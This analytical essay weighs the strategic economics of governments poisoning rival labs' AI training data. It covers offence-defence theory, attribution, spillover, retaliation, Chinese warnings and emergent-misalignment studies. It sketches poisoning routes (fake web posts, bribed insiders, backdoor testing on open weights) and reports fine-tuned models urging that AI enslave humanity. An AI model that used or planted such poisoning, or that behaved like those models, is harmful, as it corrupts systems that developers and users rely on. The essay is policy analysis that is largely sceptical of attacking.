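Garfinkel and Dafoe give a more general reason to expect the balance to change. They ask what happens when both sides put more into a conflict, and find that growth often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In their model of cyberattacks, a program has *N* unknown flaws. The attacker's effort finds *a* of them and the defender's finds *d*, both at random, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The number of flaws the attacker can expect to use is

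*a*(*N* − *d*)/*N*.

The table gives the effort at which an attacker can expect one usable flaw when *N* is 10. If a unit of effort costs the same for attacker and defender, the last column is also the ratio of their dollar costs.

| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker must find | Defender's effort per unit of attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
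| 9 | 10 | 0.9 |

The defender spends less than the attacker by the time it has found nine of the ten flaws. Halfway through, it spends $2.50 for every dollar the attacker spends, so a defender who stopped there would conclude that defence is prohibitively expensive. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, most of the flaws the attacker finds have already been fixed.

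They find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass its troops at a gap in a thinly held border, but a defender with enough troops can cover the whole border. Germany used such a gap in 1940 when it went around the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that didn't extend along the Belgian border.

This reversal occurs when four conditions hold. The defence must win wherever it is at full strength, and the defender must eventually be able to reach full strength everywhere. Until then, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. The overall result must also depend on the local results, so that an attacker who fails everywhere gains nothing.

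Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably fails the condition that a defender can reach full strength everywhere. Interceptors sometimes miss, so even a large number of them can't guarantee a ship's safety. If ten missiles face ten interceptors that each work half the time, five get through on average. If both sides double their numbers, ten get through. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

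They don't discuss training data, but their conditions suggest that the answer depends on where the data comes from. A laboratory could eventually check every document in a fixed collection of licensed books. It can't do this for the open web, because the web grows every day and an attacker can always add another page. Moving from web text to a fixed collection would let the laboratory win by spending more.

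Some rivals will find this move harder than others. In *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, a China Daily report (Zou, 2025), Zhang Xi of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications says Chinese text makes up only 1.3% of the data in the world's large-model datasets. Copyright restrictions and the shortage of good text push Chinese developers towards machine translations and generated text, which he thinks makes the pollution worse. The report also covers a warning from China's Ministry of State Security about "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output becomes training data for the next. Generated text therefore avoids the problem only if the model that writes it is sound.

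Chinese researchers were working on defences by 2023. The South China Morning Post's *Google AI expert warns of ‘data poisoning’* (2023) describes a technique for removing harmful data before training. One of the scientists, Li, wrote that such work needed more computing power than ordinary AI tasks and perhaps a new architecture.

The defender can also raise the attacker's costs. US Cyber Command uploads malware samples to VirusTotal, a public website, so that anyone can learn to block them. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), in *Persistent Engagement and Cost Imposition*, note that an attacker who wants to regain the initiative then has to spend time and money on a new version. Laboratories could share contaminated documents in the same way, so that one laboratory's discovery would stop the attack from working on any of them.

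Someone who favours contamination might welcome this extra work, since permanently raising a rival's costs does more lasting harm than spoiling one training run. This argument is reasonable if clean data stays more expensive or less useful than the data it replaced, and if the rival wouldn't have bought the clean data anyway.

### An attacker who can't see the result

Calculating *k* requires knowing how much the rival lost. The attacker usually won't know this, because it can't see what the rival does with the planted text.

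An attacker who doesn't know which attacks work wastes money on the ones that don't. Suppose an attacker spends $1 million a year on each of five ways of planting data, and only one works, costing the rival $10 million a year. With all five running, *k* is 2. If the attacker could identify the one that works, it would drop the others and raise *k* to 10 the next year. Otherwise it has to keep paying for all five or risk dropping the wrong one.

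Fischerkeller and Harknett are more hopeful about measuring the results of cyber operations generally, because companies and governments collect a lot of data on intrusions. They would look, for example, at whether an adversary's presence in American infrastructure is brief or lasting. Contaminated text provides much less evidence, because the rival downloads it along with billions of other pages and uses it internally.

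Public models are a partial exception. An attacker who has planted a false claim can ask the rival's chatbot about it, and if the rival releases the model's weights, the attacker can test a backdoor as often as it likes. DeepSeek publishes its models, so an American agency could examine them more easily than a Chinese agency could examine an unreleased American one. Neither agency could test a military system this way. Even with a chatbot, a false answer may come from a live search or from somebody else's text.

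The attacker also can't easily call off the operation. It can delete its own pages, but not the copies in web archives or in datasets that other people have downloaded. If two governments settled a dispute in 2027, text that one of them had planted in 2026 could still end up in a model released in 2028. This doesn't change *k* as normally calculated, since the rival's loss is the same whether or not the attacker still wants it, but it matters a great deal to a government that may later need the rival's cooperation.

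Uncertainty can also help the attacker. The rival doesn't know what is in its data either, and may pay for a search that finds nothing. But an attacker who doesn't know about the search can't use it to decide whether to spend more.

### Everyone trains on the same web

Text planted on the open web can also reach the attacker's own companies and allies. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Staheli (2026) describes how an attacker could put fabricated blog posts and forum threads on platforms that an organisation is likely to scrape, but other developers scrape the same platforms.

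The contest model can include this damage. If every dollar spent on the attack also destroys *h* dollars' worth of the attacker's own work, attacking is better than building only if

*k* > (1 + *h*)*y*/*x*,

where *x* is the attacker's effort and *y* the rival's. The laggard in the earlier example needed a *k* above 2.5. If each dollar of attack also costs it 50 cents of its own work, it needs a *k* above 3.75. A government might reasonably count damage to its allies in *h* as well.

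Companies also depend on their rivals' finished models. South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that more Chinese developers are using relay services, middlemen that provide access to Claude and GPT models not officially supported in mainland China. If a Chinese operation made those models less reliable, some of the harm would fall on the Chinese developers who use them.

Some of the damage may fall on people who aren't competing. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed than the big chatbots, because their models often use narrower datasets and go through fewer security checks. The article gives no examples, but the claim is plausible. A large laboratory can afford filters that a hospital group can't, so contaminated text that fails to damage its intended target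 may still get into a smaller model.

An attacker can limit the spillover by paying an insider or a data supplier to put the false examples into one company's dataset. Writing the text in the rival's language might also help, though most large developers train on many languages.

### Retaliation, law and China's warnings

Conti recommends that the United States use data poisoning, but he also warns in Articles of War that it is "a reciprocal threat that adversaries are actively developing". American classifiers trained on contaminated terrain data might misread a battlefield. Targeting systems might mistake friendly forces for enemies, and logistics software might give critical supplies a low priority. He wants the United States to improve its own defences as well as carry out attacks.

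Even a modest risk of retaliation can change the result. In one of the earlier examples, a $1 million attack cost the rival an expected $3 million, so *k* was 3. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the rival finds out and does $50 million of damage in return. The attacker's expected cost rises from $1 million to $6 million, and *k* falls to 0.5.

Conti also warns that if an adversary's corrupted system kills civilians, the adversary may blame the United States, especially if it has evidence of interference. He accepts that poisoning could weaken trust in AI worldwide, but thinks protecting American troops justifies the risk.

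Conti's legal argument doesn't fully cover the economic strategy. Approval under Title 50 doesn't make a covert action legal in the country where it takes place. The law of armed conflict applies only during a conflict, but he would have planners follow its principles in peacetime as a matter of policy. One principle, distinction, requires attackers to aim at military targets and spare civilian ones. He would corrupt a surveillance model that identifies military vehicles, but not systems that support civilian infrastructure.

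A general language model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the same model may help an army, a hospital and a school. A campaign to slow a rival's commercial laboratories would mainly target civilian companies, so Conti's own principles count against it.

Chinese officials have warned about contaminated data for over a year. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that training data containing as little as 0.01% false text could raise harmful output by 11.2%. UDN's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* summarises a longer warning from April 2026, in which the ministry said that poisoning often serves unfair commercial competition, may involve espionage and increasingly crosses borders. Much of the warning concerned fake product reviews and manipulated rankings, but the ministry also said that hostile foreign forces might use the same methods to spread political rumours. It told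 AI companies to check the sources of their training text and keep records so they could trace it.

Within weeks, China's internet regulator added data poisoning to a four-month enforcement campaign against AI abuses, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* reports that penalties range from fines and service suspension to criminal referral.

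None of this shows that a foreign government has contaminated Chinese training data. Shen Yang, a Tsinghua University professor whom Zou also quotes, says manipulation of AI data usually involves isolated acts, not coordinated conspiracies. But the warnings make China more likely to treat any operation it discovers as a hostile act, since its security ministry has told the public to expect such operations.

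They may also lead officials to see attacks that aren't there. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), a Chinese journal article from November 2025 discusses poisoning alongside "ideological attack", and in a post that December a ministry complained of models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". Zhang's example of malicious poisoning is foreign-made models that generated separatist content about Tibet. A model could pick that up from ordinary foreign newspapers, without anyone planting it. If China retaliated for such content, it would harm other countries over an attack that nobody had made.

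In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" (The New Indian Express, *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*). He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, but *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. He called for independent control of core technologies. A scandal over poisoned training data would strengthen the case for such control, and might leave foreign attackers with fewer ways into Chinese systems.

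Advocates can answer that China and others will develop these methods whatever the United States does, so restraint wouldn't prevent attacks on American models. That may be true, but it is an argument for spending on defence and doesn't show that attacking first brings a better return.

### Hidden faults in powerful models

The cost comparison treats a damaged model as a loss to its owner. If the model stays in use, it may also be dangerous to everyone else, and its faults may differ from those the attacker intended.

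Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also misbehaved in ways unrelated to programming. They call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o. After fine-tuning, it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. It said that AI should enslave humanity when asked for philosophical reflections, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The effect also appeared in a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

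An attacker who wants a rival's coding assistant to produce slightly worse software could therefore end up making it give users dangerous advice. Other narrow training data could have the same effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) lists incorrect medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks among the kinds that have.

The size of the effect is hard to predict without testing. In that paper, up to 60% of answers were misaligned when models were trained on one selected 5% of the bad examples, but only 20% were misaligned when models were trained on a different 5%.

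*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives a less alarming account, in which bad behaviour weakens as questions become less similar to the training examples in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training examples and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. The format of the training data also made a large difference. A developer who suspected a particular dataset could use this pattern to decide what to test first. An attacker could use it to limit the damage, but only with access to the rival's model or a close substitute.

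These results come from fine-tuning, in which the researchers chose the training examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) calls the effect "an easy path for bad actors to misalign a model across the board". That is a fair description of what an insider or a dishonest data supplier could do, but it is much less certain to apply to somebody posting bad code on the web, because the code would be a tiny part of pretraining and the developer would train the model further afterwards. The effect also disappeared when the user in the training examples had deliberately asked for insecure code, according to a referee's report published with *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

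Repair may be easier than some of this research suggests. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* compares ways to stop misbehaviour from spreading during training, such as mixing in safe examples. None fully prevented the spread while preserving the narrow behaviour. But the victim of an attack doesn't want to keep the narrow behaviour, so it can use stronger methods that remove both that behaviour and the wider misbehaviour.

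Contamination could also make the competition more dangerous. In what political scientists call a "security dilemma", one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Robert Jervis's argument that the dilemma gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, because countries feel more threatened and have more reason to strike first. A government that expected sabotage might hurry to finish a model before anyone could interfere, and skip some tests that would have found a fault.

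Cheaper attacks may not always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and less costly. This is a model of war, and there is no comparable evidence on whether fear of contaminated data has made any laboratory work faster.

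Fear of sabotage could do more immediate harm to cooperation on safety. Chinese officials raised AI safety with American officials and companies in the weeks before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”*, which relays a Financial Times report. There was already suspicion on the Chinese side, where Global Times, a nationalist Communist Party newspaper, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of risking a zero-sum contest over AI safety. If either government caught the other planting data, laboratories would have good reason to refuse each other's safety tests and incident records, because a rival could have altered those files too.

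People who think a rival's AI project is the main danger can argue that slowing it down makes everyone safer. This reasoning, which is behind MAIM, makes sense for sabotage that stops a project. It makes much less sense for a backdoor, because the model keeps running with a fault its owner doesn't know about. A visible loss of quality would be safer for bystanders, but attackers would find it the hardest effect to produce from outside.

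### Whether higher costs change a rival's mind

Some advocates of cost imposition hope that a rival will not only be weakened but also decide that competing is too expensive. There are good reasons to doubt that the rival will decide this.

Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Harknett, of the University of Cincinnati, think that the idea of changing an adversary's mind by raising its costs comes from nuclear and conventional strategy and works badly in cyberspace. Computer networks keep states in constant contact, and states can make real gains there without starting a war, so the threat of higher costs won't stop them from acting. The two instead recommend "persistent engagement", which means continually exploiting an adversary's weaknesses while closing one's own. The adversary may suffer costs, but the security comes from holding the initiative rather than from changing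 its mind.

Their main example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran disinformation campaigns. According to press reports, Cyber Command got into its systems before the 2018 American midterm elections and let the Russians know. Fischerkeller and Harknett infer from public reports that the agency's staff probably rushed to check their own security and had less time for disinformation. The mechanism is plausible, and it didn't require Russia to decide that interfering in elections was a bad idea.

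The staff had to know about the intrusion before they could waste time on it. When an operation changes conditions without the adversary noticing, Fischerkeller and Harknett call the result a benefit to the attacker rather than a cost imposed on the adversary. Most covert contamination would count as a benefit in this sense.

Borghard doubts that coercion works very well even with open military threats. For a threat to work, she writes, the target has to understand what the other side wants, expect to lose more by resisting than it would gain, believe the threat, and trust that giving in will bring relief. An attacker who contaminates data in secret makes no demand and offers no relief, so the attack can't meet these conditions.

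She reviews American threats since the end of the Cold War, including those against Iraq, Serbia, the Taliban and Libya. In nearly every case, the target refused and the United States then used force. This record is less conclusive than it looks, because she mostly examines military interventions, which tend to happen only after threats have failed, so her review would tend to miss threats that worked. She also argues, more usefully here, that leaders can gain support at home by standing up to a public foreign demand. A poisoning campaign that became public might therefore make a government more determined to build its own AI.

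Economic pressure has had similar problems. *Why the United States Needs Economic Coercion Doctrine* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the sanctions that followed Russia's 2014 attack on Ukraine as an example. The sanctions hurt Russia at first, but Washington never clearly stated when it would increase or lift them, and Russia adapted. Allies often bear some of the cost of sanctions and similar measures. Against a rival of similar strength, the article favours "shaping", which means gradually changing markets and institutions to reduce one's own vulnerability, over trying to force a quick change of policy.

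The economic case for contamination can still hold despite this criticism if its supporters count only the rival's lost work as the return, and not any discouragement the loss might cause. In the contest model, a laboratory that loses a tenth of its useful work is less likely to win, whatever its managers think about the loss. But a government that wants to change a rival's conduct has to be able to stop the pressure once the rival complies, and it can't withdraw false text that other people have already copied into their datasets.
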